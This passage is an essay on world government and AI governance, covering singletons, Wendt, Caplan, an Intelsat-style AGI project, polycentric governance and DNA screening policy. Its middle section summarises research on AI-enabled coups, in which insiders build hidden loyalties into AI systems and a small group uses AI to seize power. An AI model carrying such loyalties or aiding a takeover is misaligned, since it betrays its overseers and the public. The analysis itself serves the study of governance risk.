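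A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a superintelligent machine too powerful for anyone to resist would all be singletons. The machine would count even if it only kept the peace and people hardly noticed it. Bostrom also allows for a singleton with no ruler. Suppose many people adopted a moral code that told them to treat its followers better than outsiders. Outsiders would then gain by adopting the code too, much as countries gain by joining a large climate club. If everyone came to follow it closely enough, the world would pursue common goals without anyone in charge.

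World government is therefore only one kind of singleton, and a weak world government might not qualify. If a province could keep its own nuclear weapons and ignore the central government, the world would not have a single agency at the top. Bostrom adds that a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach.

Any singleton can solve coordination problems that rival powers may be unable to solve. The most familiar is an arms race, but Bostrom also mentions a race to settle space, in which competing colonists might use up resources that everyone could have shared, and a state or small group that uses a technological lead to harm everyone else. His last example is evolution, which could produce a world nobody would have chosen if those who reproduce or compete most ruthlessly displace everyone else. A singleton could change the rules so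 that ruthlessness no longer gave an advantage. But a singleton need not use its abilities well, since a dictator could also end every arms race by keeping all the weapons.

### Is the world heading towards one?

Bostrom's *singleton hypothesis* is that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, and he thinks this is more likely than not. One reason is that societies have grown from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and now to regional alliances and international organisations. A singleton could also form suddenly if one group gained a decisive lead in AI, or after a catastrophe, as the League of Nations and the UN followed the world wars. Better surveillance and lie detection would help a central authority, while encryption would make it harder for one to form.

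In *Why a World State is Inevitable* (2003), the political scientist Alexander Wendt guesses that a world state will emerge within 100 to 200 years. By this he means an organisation with a worldwide monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. As evidence of a trend, he cites an estimate that there were 600,000 independent political communities in 1000 BC, compared with about 200 today.

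That trend is too slow to support his guess. A fall from 600,000 to 200 in 3,000 years means the number halved about every 260 years. At that rate, going from 200 states to one would take another 2,000 years. The number also rose in the twentieth century as colonies became independent. Wendt says his argument does not depend on the date, and he relies more on two forces he thinks push states together than on the trend.

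Wendt expects two forces to move the world through five stages, though it could skip some or slip back for a time. The first is a desire for recognition. People want others to treat them as having rights, and will often fight those who refuse. The second is competition over weapons. States with no authority above them have to keep up with their rivals' arms, so war becomes more destructive.

| Stage | What states accept | Why it does not last |
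|---|---|---|
| System of states | No limits on what they do to one another | Conquered peoples rebel, and equal rivals exhaust each other |
| Society of states | Each other's right to exist | Limited wars still kill people, at a rising cost |
| World society | A duty to settle disputes peacefully | Nobody has to help the victim of an aggressor |
| Collective security | A duty to defend one another | A state can still leave and rearm |
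| World state | A common authority that can enforce these duties | Wendt expects it to be stable |

The last step is the hardest, because the great powers would have to give up the right to use force as they see fit. Wendt thinks they will do so once smaller states and armed groups have weapons destructive enough to threaten them. But great powers might react to such threats by tightening their own control instead. The weapons could also end the process before a world state forms. Wendt excludes outside shocks such as an asteroid or a plague from his claim of inevitability, but a nuclear war would come from the rivalry that is supposed to produce the world state.

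The political scientist Vaughn Shannon objected that Wendt's argument both neglects human choice and relies on it. *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project* (2005) argues that calling a world state inevitable distracts people from asking which conditions would make one possible. E-IR's *The Paradox of Path Dependence* objects more broadly to theories that give history a destination, because the end point is hard to predict if early choices shape which later ones are open. Wendt's theory is also difficult to refute, because he sets no limit on how long the "long run" may be and expects any step backwards to be followed eventually by two steps forwards. He gives good reasons to expect pressure for a world state, but that pressure may not produce one.

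### What would disappear along with the rivals

When a state goes wrong, its neighbours limit the damage, but a bad singleton would have no neighbours, so its citizens would have nowhere to go. Bostrom points out that if one country ruins its economy, others may overtake it or intervene. Its people can leave, foreign inventions reach it eventually, and reformers can point to the better life next door. These pressures can be strong. About 2.7 million people left East Germany between 1949 and 1961, when the government built the Berlin Wall to stop them. In 1989 Hungary opened its border with Austria, East Germans began leaving that way, and the regime fell within months.

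Kant preferred a voluntary federation of states to a universal monarchy. He feared that the monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and end only when it proved too large to enforce its laws. Wendt replies that modern technology allows a government to use force anywhere on the planet. This makes a world state more feasible than it was in Kant's day, but it also removes the limit on enforcement that Kant thought would end a despotic one.

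The economist Bryan Caplan makes the case for fearing a lasting world tyranny in a chapter of Bostrom and Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He asks why the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century, which tried to control nearly every part of life, did not last longer. Defeat in war ended Nazi rule after twelve years, but Hitler faced no serious opposition at home, and Caplan thinks he could have stayed in power for life with a less aggressive foreign policy. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died. Their governments were most secure while their policies were starving millions, and reform came later, when conditions were better. Caplan concludes that these systems ended because new leaders were unwilling to keep accepting the harm of totalitarian rule, not because the bad results themselves brought the systems down.

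The weak point was therefore succession. Nikita Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping let Chinese farmers work largely for themselves, and Mikhail Gorbachev lost control of his reforms. Caplan mainly attributes this pattern to the existence of freer countries alongside the totalitarian ones. Senior officials were the most likely to see that foreigners were richer and happier, and they lost faith in their own system. A regime could protect its future leaders from such doubts by isolating the country, but it would then fall behind its rivals and might eventually lose a war to them. A world government would not face this choice. It could stagnate for centuries without a rival overtaking it, and its officials would have no better system to compare it with.

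Caplan has few cases to work with, and he counts the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc as basically one. North Korea is an awkward case for him because it shows that outside examples don't always bring down a regime. It has lasted since 1948 next to a far richer South Korea, and the ruling family has managed two successions. But a similar government without neighbours might last even longer.

Such a government might not even protect people well from other disasters. In a totalitarian state, officials are afraid to report bad news, since a warning can sound like disloyalty. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. Caplan adds that these regimes can be very effective once they take a problem seriously, citing the speed of the Soviet bomb project among other examples.

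He also gives estimates, which he admits are guesses, of the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next 1,000 years and then last at least 1,000 more.

| Condition | Caplan's estimate |
|---|---|
| None: everything he knew in 2008 | 5% |
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap, and parents decide how to use it | 3% |
| The same technology, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
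| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

The last two figures differ by a factor of 250, so Caplan's argument is mostly about political unification. His estimates also imply that he gave a single world government at most about a 20 per cent chance. If the chance were higher, the 25 per cent risk under such a government would push his overall figure above 5 per cent.

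Caplan expects any world government to begin democratically, because countries would have to join by choice. He worries about what it would become later, especially if people came to believe that a grave danger justified great sacrifices. In a 2008 Econlib post, he warned that people who turn to world government to deal with global catastrophes could help bring about a worse one.

### Ruling without anyone's help

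Until now, even dictators have needed many people to obey them. In August 1991, hard-line Soviet officials detained Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow, but members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this protection. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, a small group could take and hold power without many people's cooperation.

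"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state could replace human staff with AI systems that are loyal to one person instead of to the law. Someone inside an AI company could build hidden loyalties into its systems, which might pass them on to later models and eventually to military ones. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan a coup, find weaknesses in computer systems or develop weapons that nobody else could match.

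Capable AI would also help a tyrant with the problem of succession. Caplan thought better surveillance would add little to a regime's lifespan, since secret police could already frighten ordinary dissidents. He saw hidden sceptics in the ruling party as the main threat, and imagined that brain scans or genetic tests might one day identify them. A ruler with capable AI could instead employ fewer people and instruct the systems to uphold the official doctrine after his death. He would still have to trust the systems to remain loyal, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee.

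It also weakens Wendt's reply to the fear of despotism. He argues that a world empire that denied its subjects equal rights would be unstable, because they would keep struggling for recognition. But subjects can struggle for a very long time without winning if the government needs neither their labour nor their obedience. Bostrom likewise thinks a singleton might be permanently stable if its security technology could prevent any challenge from within.

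Davidson and colleagues propose that developers forbid their models to help with coups, let outsiders test the models for secret loyalties, and give several institutions access to the most capable systems. A legislature or court with its own advanced AI would have a better chance of noticing and resisting a plot by the executive. These measures would do less against the danger Hadshar described in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, recorded in December 2025, that power could pass gradually to a small elite without a coup.

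A coup of this kind is also a danger in a divided world, and might create a singleton by itself. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note by a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, describes how the first project to build AGI could become a world government without planning to. Whoever runs the project decides whom its systems obey. If those systems quickly design far better ones, the project might be able to automate most of an economy, build an army and disarm everyone else before they could react. Forethought thinks a private company is less likely to get that far, because its government could watch it and take it over.

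In 2008 Caplan rejected a similar suggestion from Bostrom. He expected modern communications to stop anyone from keeping such a breakthrough to themselves for long enough. The evidence so far supports him, since Zhipu's free model matched the cyberattack abilities of its American rival within about five months. But five months could be long enough if AI were improving itself very fast. Forethought's scenario depends on progress that is rapid, sustained and concentrated in one project.

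### When would union be worth the risk?

A world authority could lower the risk of catastrophe but raise the risk of tyranny. To illustrate the first effect with invented numbers, suppose a divided world has a 0.2 per cent chance of catastrophe each year and a united one 0.05 per cent. The chance of getting through a century without one is then 0.998¹⁰⁰, or 0.82, for the divided world and 0.9995¹⁰⁰, or 0.95, for the united one.

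Suppose that a lasting tyranny would be as bad as the catastrophe, and that only the united world could fall into one, with probability *t*. The united world then turns out well with probability 0.95 × (1 − *t*). Union is worth it only if this exceeds 0.82, which means *t* must be below 1 − 0.82/0.95, or about 14 per cent. This corresponds to a 0.15 per cent chance of tyranny each year, the same amount by which union lowers the yearly chance of catastrophe.

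The answer changes a great deal with the inputs. Each row below alters one of them and leaves the others as they were.

| Change to the example | Union is worth it if the chance of tyranny is below |
|---|---|
| No change | 14% |
| The divided world's risk is 0.1% a year | 5% |
| The divided world's risk is 1% a year | 62% |
| Union lowers the risk only to 0.15% a year | 5% |
| Tyranny is half as bad as the catastrophe | 28% |
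| Tyranny is twice as bad as the catastrophe | 7% |
| The divided world also has a 5% chance of lasting tyranny | 18% |
| The danger lasts only 20 years | 3% |
| The danger lasts 1,000 years | 78% |

Caplan estimates a 25 per cent chance of tyranny under a single government over 1,000 years. Union would be worth that risk if a divided world faced a constant 0.2 per cent annual risk, because it would then have only about a 14 per cent chance of surviving the whole period. Union would not be worth it if the 25 per cent chance applied to a single century. Caplan would probably reject the assumption of a constant 0.2 per cent risk, since he thinks people often exaggerate dangers and underrate the benefits of doing nothing. People who agree about the risk of tyranny can therefore still disagree about world government, if they differ on how dangerous a divided world is and how long that danger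 will last.

The danger also depends on how bad the tyranny would be. A catastrophe that killed 15 per cent of humanity, the lower limit of what Bostrom counts as devastation, would leave most people alive and able to rebuild. A permanent tyranny might never end, and Caplan suggests that an eternity of it could be worse than extinction. But people living under a mild autocracy might much prefer it to extinction or a catastrophe that killed 15 per cent of humanity.

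The example also treats union as a single choice with a fixed risk of tyranny. In practice, the risk would depend on how people designed and created the authority. Bostrom warns that trying to impose a singleton by force could start a war, which would increase the risk of catastrophe.

### Mutual restraint

In *Bounding Power*, the political scientist Daniel Deudney rejects the choice between rival states and a world ruler. He traces a tradition of thought that treats both anarchy and hierarchy as threats to security, because people can be killed by outsiders if there is no common authority and by their own rulers if that authority is unchecked. His alternative is a union in which the parts restrain one another and no centre dominates. The union has to cover a larger area as weapons become more destructive, and since the invention of nuclear weapons it has had to cover the whole world.

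Deudney's best-known example is the early United States. The constitution of 1787 gave the states a common government, but they kept their own militias, the federal army was small, and Congress, the president and the courts could check one another. For about seventy years this prevented a major war between the states and a central despotism. It also protected slavery for most of that time, and broke down in a civil war over slavery that killed more than 600,000 soldiers. The mutual restraint that can keep a powerful centre from oppressing people can also keep it from stopping oppression by one of the parts.

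For a dangerous technology, the same idea might mean that no government could use a weapon without the agreement of others, or that each could inspect the rest. Such a union would be safer from abuse than a world state with a monopoly of force, though probably worse at stopping a powerful member that broke the rules. Wendt objects to dividing control of force in this way because he thinks the world will remain unstable as long as great powers can use violence without answering to anyone. But his own world state need not be very centralised, and could leave culture and economic policy to its members, rely on national armies and make decisions through wide deliberation instead of a single leader.

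### Democratic government for the world

The philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö defends a true world government in *Global Democracy* (2008). He argues that solving the problems of war, global injustice and environmental damage requires one, and that it should answer to a parliament elected by the people of the world. Voters could then remove a bad government, which would give them some of the protection that rival states provide now. Bostrom similarly suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might be better than the present system at preventing a totalitarian one.

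Elections protect people only while the government keeps holding them fairly. Elected leaders have dismantled many democracies from within, and a world democracy could not rely on foreign governments to shelter its exiles or criticise a stolen vote. Size would also be a problem, since each member of an 800-seat parliament would represent about ten million people. Wendt accepts that voters in a world state would be far from those who govern them, but notes that large democracies already cope with this. He also asks whether the present system is any better for outsiders. When a powerful state bombs another country, the people there have no vote or court through which to hold it to account.

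A world democracy could restore some of the missing pressures by preserving real differences between its regions. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately keep a variety of societies within it. People could then move from a badly run region to a better one, and reformers would still have examples to learn from. But the central government would have to tolerate this variety, and the worst governments would be the least willing to.

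Another way to reduce the danger is to limit the authority's task and how long it lasts. The Roman Republic appointed dictators for emergencies, normally for no more than six months, and for centuries they gave up their powers as expected. Then in 82 BC Sulla became dictator with no time limit, after his army had taken Rome, and in 44 BC Julius Caesar became dictator for life. Time limits had worked as long as no dictator commanded an army more loyal to him than to the republic. A world authority with AI systems loyal to its leaders could escape its limits as Sulla did.

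### A jointly owned AI project

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explores how such limits could apply to the development of AGI, using the example of the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. The United States could have built the network alone, but it wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War, so in 1964 it founded Intelsat with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. They agreed to start quickly under interim rules that favoured the United States and to negotiate permanent ones later.

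Members paid for the system and had votes in proportion to their expected use of it. The United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes and was guaranteed at least 50.5 per cent. For fourteen kinds of important decision it also needed another 12.5 per cent, so it had to win over at least some Europeans. On some of these, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent if members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly that share, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them permanently. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

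Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached every continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. Permanent rules that took effect in 1973 capped the American share of the votes at 40 per cent, and the American company that had managed the network began to hand over control. Forethought treats this as proof that several countries can build a strategically important technology together. It does not claim that a joint project would be the best way to build AGI, and it acknowledges that the stakes and military uses of AGI are greater than those of satellite communications.

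A later note, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), sketches an "Intelsat for AGI". Its nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. All members would stop training the most advanced models outside the project. The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, enough to settle most questions alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to give an AI or whether to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of at least six founders. The United States could therefore block these decisions, but would need five other founders to agree before making them.

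The note also proposes physical checks against a US takeover. Half the data centres would be in other founding countries, and the leaders of each founding country could shut down any data centre with a kill switch. If technically feasible, the project would encrypt its models and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could use the models unless two-thirds of the founders consented. These measures resemble Deudney's idea of mutual restraint. They would make a secret takeover harder, but American soldiers could still seize the data centres on American soil, and engineers might be able to disable the switches.

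A coalition of democracies would give most of the world little say. Forethought prefers one partly because it doubts that the United States would accept equal terms with everyone. It also cites a 24-country survey in which 64 per cent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join. Forethought argues too that going from one ruler to a coalition of hundreds of millions of people adds far more moral diversity than going from the coalition to all eight billion. That may be true, but billions of people could still object to living under decisions they had no part in making.

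Countries that stayed out but agreed not to train the most advanced models would get cheap access to the project's AI, a share of its equity and promises to respect their sovereignty. China could join later but would not be a founder, and Forethought admits that leaving it out could lead to a race or conflict. If the Chinese government believed the project might soon dominate the world, it would have little reason to trust a promise to respect its sovereignty.

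Bostrom (2025) has since proposed, in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, leaving development to companies, encouraging people around the world to buy shares in them, and having governments set the rules. He thinks this is more practical than an Intelsat-style project if AGI is close, because it builds on the present arrangement, but says he does not have very high conviction in it. Forethought's objection to private projects applies here too. Company boards were not designed to govern political power, and shareholders, even if widely spread, would still be a small part of humanity.

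Forethought's draft treaty would be temporary, like the first Intelsat agreement. Its members would have to negotiate permanent rules within five years of building AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. This would let them postpone decisions about a world government until they knew more and had better AI to advise them. In 1973 the United States gave up its majority in Intelsat, a satellite network, and lost some influence over telephone and television links. But it would lose far more by giving up a majority in the project that built AGI, and by then the other members might no longer be able to make it keep its word.

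## Can many centres of decision do the work of one?

People who call for a world authority usually assume that a worldwide problem needs a single decision-maker. *Polycentric governance* is the main alternative. Many partly independent centres of decision, such as cities, states, treaty bodies and trade associations, make their own rules and adjust to one another. If one fails or becomes oppressive, the others remain.

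The idea comes from a dispute about local government. In the 1950s many scholars thought American metropolitan areas were chaotic because each had so many overlapping authorities. In 1961 Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren replied that different services work best at different scales, so a region may need authorities of several sizes. Vincent's wife, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, spent decades testing such claims and shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics.

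### What fishers and farmers worked out for themselves

Elinor Ostrom's best-known research was on resources that many people share and can use up, such as fisheries, forests and irrigation water. Standard theory treated these as prisoner's dilemmas, in which users would ruin the resource unless somebody outside the group took control. In *Polycentric Governance of Complex Economic Systems*, Ostrom recounts how her team screened more than 500 case studies for comparable ones. In the final set, 18 of the 25 irrigation systems run by farmers performed well. Of 44 groups of coastal fishers, 33 had made informal rules about who could fish where and how.

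Researchers may prefer to write about successful villages, so these proportions could be too high. But a later comparison of irrigation systems in Nepal also found that systems run by farmers produced more rice, distributed water more fairly and stayed in better repair than those run by the government.

Ostrom and her colleagues then recreated the problem in a laboratory. Eight students each divided their tokens between a safe investment and a shared one, whose returns fell if the group put in too much. The group would have earned most by putting 36 tokens into the shared investment, and game theory predicted that selfish players would put in 64. Students who could not talk put in even more. When students could meet between rounds, they earned much more, although nobody could enforce their promises. Groups that talked and chose their own system of fines earned 90 per cent of the maximum possible,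 even after paying the fines.

Weak enforcement by outsiders worked less well than discussion in a similar game played in Colombian villages. Some players could discuss how much to take from an imaginary forest, while others faced an official limit with a 1 in 16 chance of inspection each round. Those under the official limit took more.

### From fisheries to the atmosphere

*A Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change* (Ostrom, 2009) argued that people should not wait for a world agreement before cutting emissions. Many cuts also benefit those who make them, through lower fuel bills or cleaner local air. Since contributions add up, a city's efforts help even if the next city does nothing.

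She and her followers expect several mechanisms to make dispersed action work. One is trial and error. Berkeley, California, offered to pay for solar panels and insulation and let owners repay it through their property taxes over 20 years. Applicants claimed the first $1.5 million within ten minutes. In 2008, Colorado passed a law that let its towns set up similar schemes. *Advantages of a Polycentric Approach to Climate Change Policy* (2015), by the legal scholar Daniel Cole, counts this kind of learning as one of two chief advantages. The other is that smaller groups communicate more, which helps them build trust. People are more willing to make sacrifices if they can see that others are making them too.

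Many centres can also draw on local knowledge. In the late 1980s, fishers in Newfoundland warned that the cod were close to collapse. The Canadian government trusted its own scientific model, which was wrong, and by 1992 it had to ban cod fishing. Finally, when there are many centres, one can fail without causing the rest to fail.

Ostrom admitted that local efforts had not cut emissions nearly enough. Such efforts also suffer from *leakage*, where a restriction in one place moves the harmful activity to another. If a region cuts 100 tonnes of emissions but factories that move abroad emit 30 of them there, global emissions still fall by 70 tonnes. Global emissions kept rising for well over a decade after her paper, so dispersed action has not been enough by itself. But some national experiments have helped everyone. Germany's generous payments for solar power in the 2000s, for example, created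 a market that helped make solar panels cheap worldwide.

Ostrom found no single rule that all the successful fishing and farming groups shared, but she did find eight broad conditions. More than 100 later studies examined these conditions, and about two-thirds of the studies supported them. Only some of the conditions hold between states.

| Ostrom's condition | Does it hold at world scale? |
|---|---|
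| Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | Often not. No country can shut another out of the atmosphere |
| Rules that suit local conditions and share costs fairly | Partly. Treaties can set different terms, but states dispute what is fair |
| Most users help to make the rules | Partly. Governments do, but most of the people affected do not |
| Users, or people who answer to them, do the monitoring | It depends on the technology. Scientists can measure CFCs in the air, but not work inside a laboratory |
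| Penalties start small and grow | Rarely. Powerful states can ignore them |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | Rarely |
| Higher authorities accept the users' right to make rules | Yes. States have no higher authority |
| Small bodies sit within larger ones | Partly. The top layer is weak |

In some ways governments are better placed to cooperate than strangers in a laboratory experiment. There are fewer than 200 of them, they talk constantly, and each has a reputation to protect. The conditions for cooperation that they lack matter most for technologies that states can develop in secret. Trial and error also works better for home insulation schemes than for engineered viruses, which could spread after a single mistake.

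### One organisation or several?

*The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (2011), by the political scientists Robert Keohane and David Victor, applied similar thinking to treaties. It used the term *regime complex* for a loose set of agreements and organisations that each deal with part of a problem, with none in overall charge. For climate, the set included the UN climate convention, the Montreal Protocol, World Bank funds and deals among small groups of countries. Keohane and Victor thought it had grown up because governments wanted different things and were unsure what a comprehensive treaty would cost them. Its advantages were that rules could differ between issues and that states could change one part without renegotiating the rest. But they warned that the rules could also conflict and that countries could choose the weakest.

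In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) used the history of treaties to ask whether one central organisation should govern AI.

| Criterion | What it favours | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Political power | One body | Environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of clashing with the World Trade Organization (WTO) |
| Efficiency | One body | Hundreds of overlapping environmental agreements are expensive to take part in, especially for poorer countries |
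| Slowness | Several bodies | The Kyoto Protocol on climate took three years to negotiate and another eight to take effect |
| Brittleness | Several bodies, though design matters more | The International Labour Organization had great difficulty reforming itself in the 1990s |
| Wide membership or strict rules | Several bodies | Negotiators weakened the 2015 Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join |
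| Forum shopping | Either | Rich countries moved talks on intellectual property to bodies that suited them |
| Coordination | Either | Separate trade agreements eventually merged into the WTO, but this took decades |

*Forum shopping* means choosing the organisation most likely to give the answer one wants. Powerful countries are best at it, but it can also help when negotiations stall. Campaigners for a ban on landmines, for example, left a stalled forum and got a treaty elsewhere.

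A central body's power matters for more than prestige. The Montreal Protocol encouraged companies to replace CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which spare the ozone layer but strongly warm the climate. No organisation had authority over both the ozone and climate treaties, so the contradiction lasted for decades, until the protocol's members agreed to cut HFCs as well.

Cihon and colleagues call a central body brittle because its failure would affect many issues at once, whereas a set of separate bodies fails completely only if all of them fail together. Suppose five bodies each have an independent 20 per cent chance of failing. If any one of them can do the job, such as publishing a good safety test, the job goes undone only if all five fail, and the chance of that is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03 per cent. If the job needs all five, as when each polices the dangerous laboratories in its own region,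 the chance that at least one fails is about 67 per cent.

Lobbyists can also capture a central body more easily, since they have only one target. Spreading decisions across many bodies doesn't fully solve this, because the largest companies and states can afford to send people to every meeting and small countries can't.

The evidence consists of selected examples rather than a systematic count, and some of them support both sides. The WTO is the paper's main example of central power, but its appeals court stopped hearing new cases in December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of judges. Cihon and colleagues think a well-designed central body could be valuable, but that a bad one could be worse than fragmentation because it would be hard to replace. They expected fragmentation to persist and suggested monitoring whether the separate bodies contradicted each other,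 cooperated and filled gaps. Fragmentation has persisted, as governments have created several bodies for AI, including a UN panel and a separate organisation in Shanghai.

Maas's later book, *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2025), pays more attention to change. AI could create a need for new rules, give governments new ways to make and enforce them, or make powerful states less willing to accept limits. An arrangement that suits AI now may stop suiting it. For instance, a body that controlled AI by watching large data centres would lose much of its power if developers learned to train dangerous models on a few chips. The possibility of such changes makes it less important to choose the right degree of centralisation at the start and more important to be able to change it later.

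### A hard case: synthetic DNA

Biologists can order DNA online by sending a company the sequence they want, which the company then makes and mails to them. Almost all customers have ordinary reasons, but someone could order parts of a dangerous virus. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* reports that in 2006 a buyer obtained a fragment of smallpox DNA from a supplier that had not vetted the order adequately.

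*Screening* is meant to prevent this. Software compares each order with a list of *sequences of concern*, which are stretches of genetic material linked to dangerous germs or toxins. The supplier also checks who the customer is. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* finds that recent national and industry standards agree on the main steps. Under these standards, suppliers should verify every customer's identity and, if an order contains a sequence of concern, check that the customer is a legitimate user with a legitimate purpose.

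Companies in the International Gene Synthesis Consortium have long screened orders voluntarily, but governments have been slower to act. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* sorts countries into those with formal policies, those that rely on guidance or voluntary standards, and those with none of these. An international technical standard has existed since 2024, but no country has to adopt it. The European Commission has included screening in a proposed biotechnology law, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation.

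The United States replaced its own 2024 framework with a stricter policy on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone with federal money for life sciences research will have to buy DNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers, screen every order of at least 50 *nucleotides* (the units of DNA) and report suspicious orders. The policy also covers new *benchtop synthesisers*, machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. These must refuse any job that an approved screening system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from getting more for up to five years.

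The policy takes full effect in October 2027, but it leaves out privately funded buyers. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that about a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. The biosecurity researcher Gigi Gronvall says in a Chinese news report, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), that the policy applies only inside the United States. The policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy-backs for benchtop machines already in use, but does not require this.

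DNA suppliers that serve only private customers have little reason to pay for screening, and those that do screen must compete with them. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and some of the companies facing it have asked for a law. In June 2026 leaders of American DNA manufacturers joined the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI in calling for mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Both houses of Congress have bills on the subject, but neither bill has become law.

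Even companies that screen orders can miss dangerous ones. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* describes a 2024 test in which researchers placed disguised orders for material from a dangerous virus, and 36 of 38 companies were willing to supply it. Twelve of the 36 or so companies involved belonged to the industry consortium. The consortium called the test misleading because the suppliers knew the orders came from people linked to prominent laboratories and had screened them correctly. The result may overstate how easily a stranger could buy such material, but it shows that following existing procedures was not enough to stop a disguised order. Since October 2025, suppliers have been able to take blind tests run by independent organisations, according to *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers*.

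In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad and colleagues (2026) set out goals for 2030 on behalf of Sentinel Bio, which funds work in this field. They want more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen, and 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Suppose that 80 of 100 suppliers screen and 72 of those catch a particular dangerous order. A buyer who knows which of the other 28 to use can still get the order filled. Leakage can therefore cancel all the protection that careful suppliers provide, whereas with emissions it cancels only part of what careful regions achieve.

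This is why Monrad and colleagues also want to keep potential attackers uncertain about which suppliers might let an order through. A buyer who had to choose at random would have a 72 per cent chance of being refused, and if suppliers reported refusals, the police might find the buyer before a second attempt. Partial screening can therefore deter some people, so the problem is a little less severe than a pure weakest-link problem. But it would offer little protection against a buyer with inside information or a government that makes its own DNA.

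### What to decide together and what to leave alone

A system with many centres of decision fails when one defector is enough to cause the harm it is meant to prevent. DNA suppliers have had years to develop good practices, learn from one another and build trust, as Ostrom would recommend, and they have produced useful standards. But they can't make an unwilling company adopt those standards, and a dangerous buyer needs only one such company.

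A single centre of decision fails when nobody yet knows the right rule, because it applies the same mistake everywhere. The Kyoto Protocol let rich countries meet part of their targets by paying for emission cuts in poorer ones. Ostrom cites research on factories that received more than €4.7 billion for destroying the greenhouse gas HFC-23, when the cuts would have cost about €100 million. Some factories made extra gas to collect the money. If different regions had tried different schemes first, governments might have noticed the flaw more cheaply.

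Having many centres of decision brings the benefits of variety only if the centres really differ. Yang and Sandberg (2023), in *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks*, review evidence that groups with varied knowledge often do better than groups whose members know and think much the same things. If twenty governments copy the same rule from one another, they will learn little more than a single government would.

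Every DNA supplier needs to screen orders, but nobody is sure how best to do it. The 2024 American framework would have started with orders of at least 200 nucleotides and later lowered the limit to 50, and AI can now design harmful sequences that don't closely resemble any on a screening list. A worldwide agreement could sensibly require every supplier and every maker of DNA synthesis machines to screen and to pass independent tests. Countries could still choose their own penalties and ways of checking customers, and companies could compete to develop better software. The Montreal Protocol similarly fixed the dates for ending CFC production but let each government decide whether to use taxes, permits or bans.

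Cihon and colleagues suggest a version of this for AI, in which a central framework contains separate agreements on particular issues. States could join some agreements without accepting all of them, and rules could expire unless members renewed them. Reluctant powers could take part more easily, but they would probably stay out of the agreements that restricted them most.

Somebody also has to decide which matters go to a higher authority. The principle of *subsidiarity* holds that a higher authority should act only when lower ones cannot achieve the aim well enough. Pope Pius XI stated it in its classic form in 1931, and the European Union's treaties have included it since the 1990s. The principle puts the burden of proof on those who want to move a decision upwards. Unlike Oates's decentralisation theorem, it doesn't depend on assumptions about costs, but people can disagree about what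 counts as "well enough".

The EU has a procedure for such disagreements. If national parliaments with a third of the votes object that a proposed law breaches subsidiarity, the European Commission has to reconsider it. Parliaments reached that threshold three times in the procedure's first decade, and the Commission withdrew one of the proposals. Governments can also challenge a law at the EU's Court of Justice, but in three decades the court struck down no law for breaching subsidiarity. A check that depends on the central institutions' own judgement may therefore be fairly weak, and the world as a whole has no equivalent court or vote by national parliaments.

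The Montreal Protocol does not rely on such a check. Its binding votes apply only to chemicals already on the list. Adding a new one requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. An agreement on screening DNA orders could work the same way. A majority of members could vote to lower the minimum length at which orders must be screened, while an extension to other methods of altering microbes would bind only the countries that accepted it. Governments would know what they were giving up when they joined. But any country that refused the extension would leave the same kind of gap for the new methods that worldwide screening was supposed to close.
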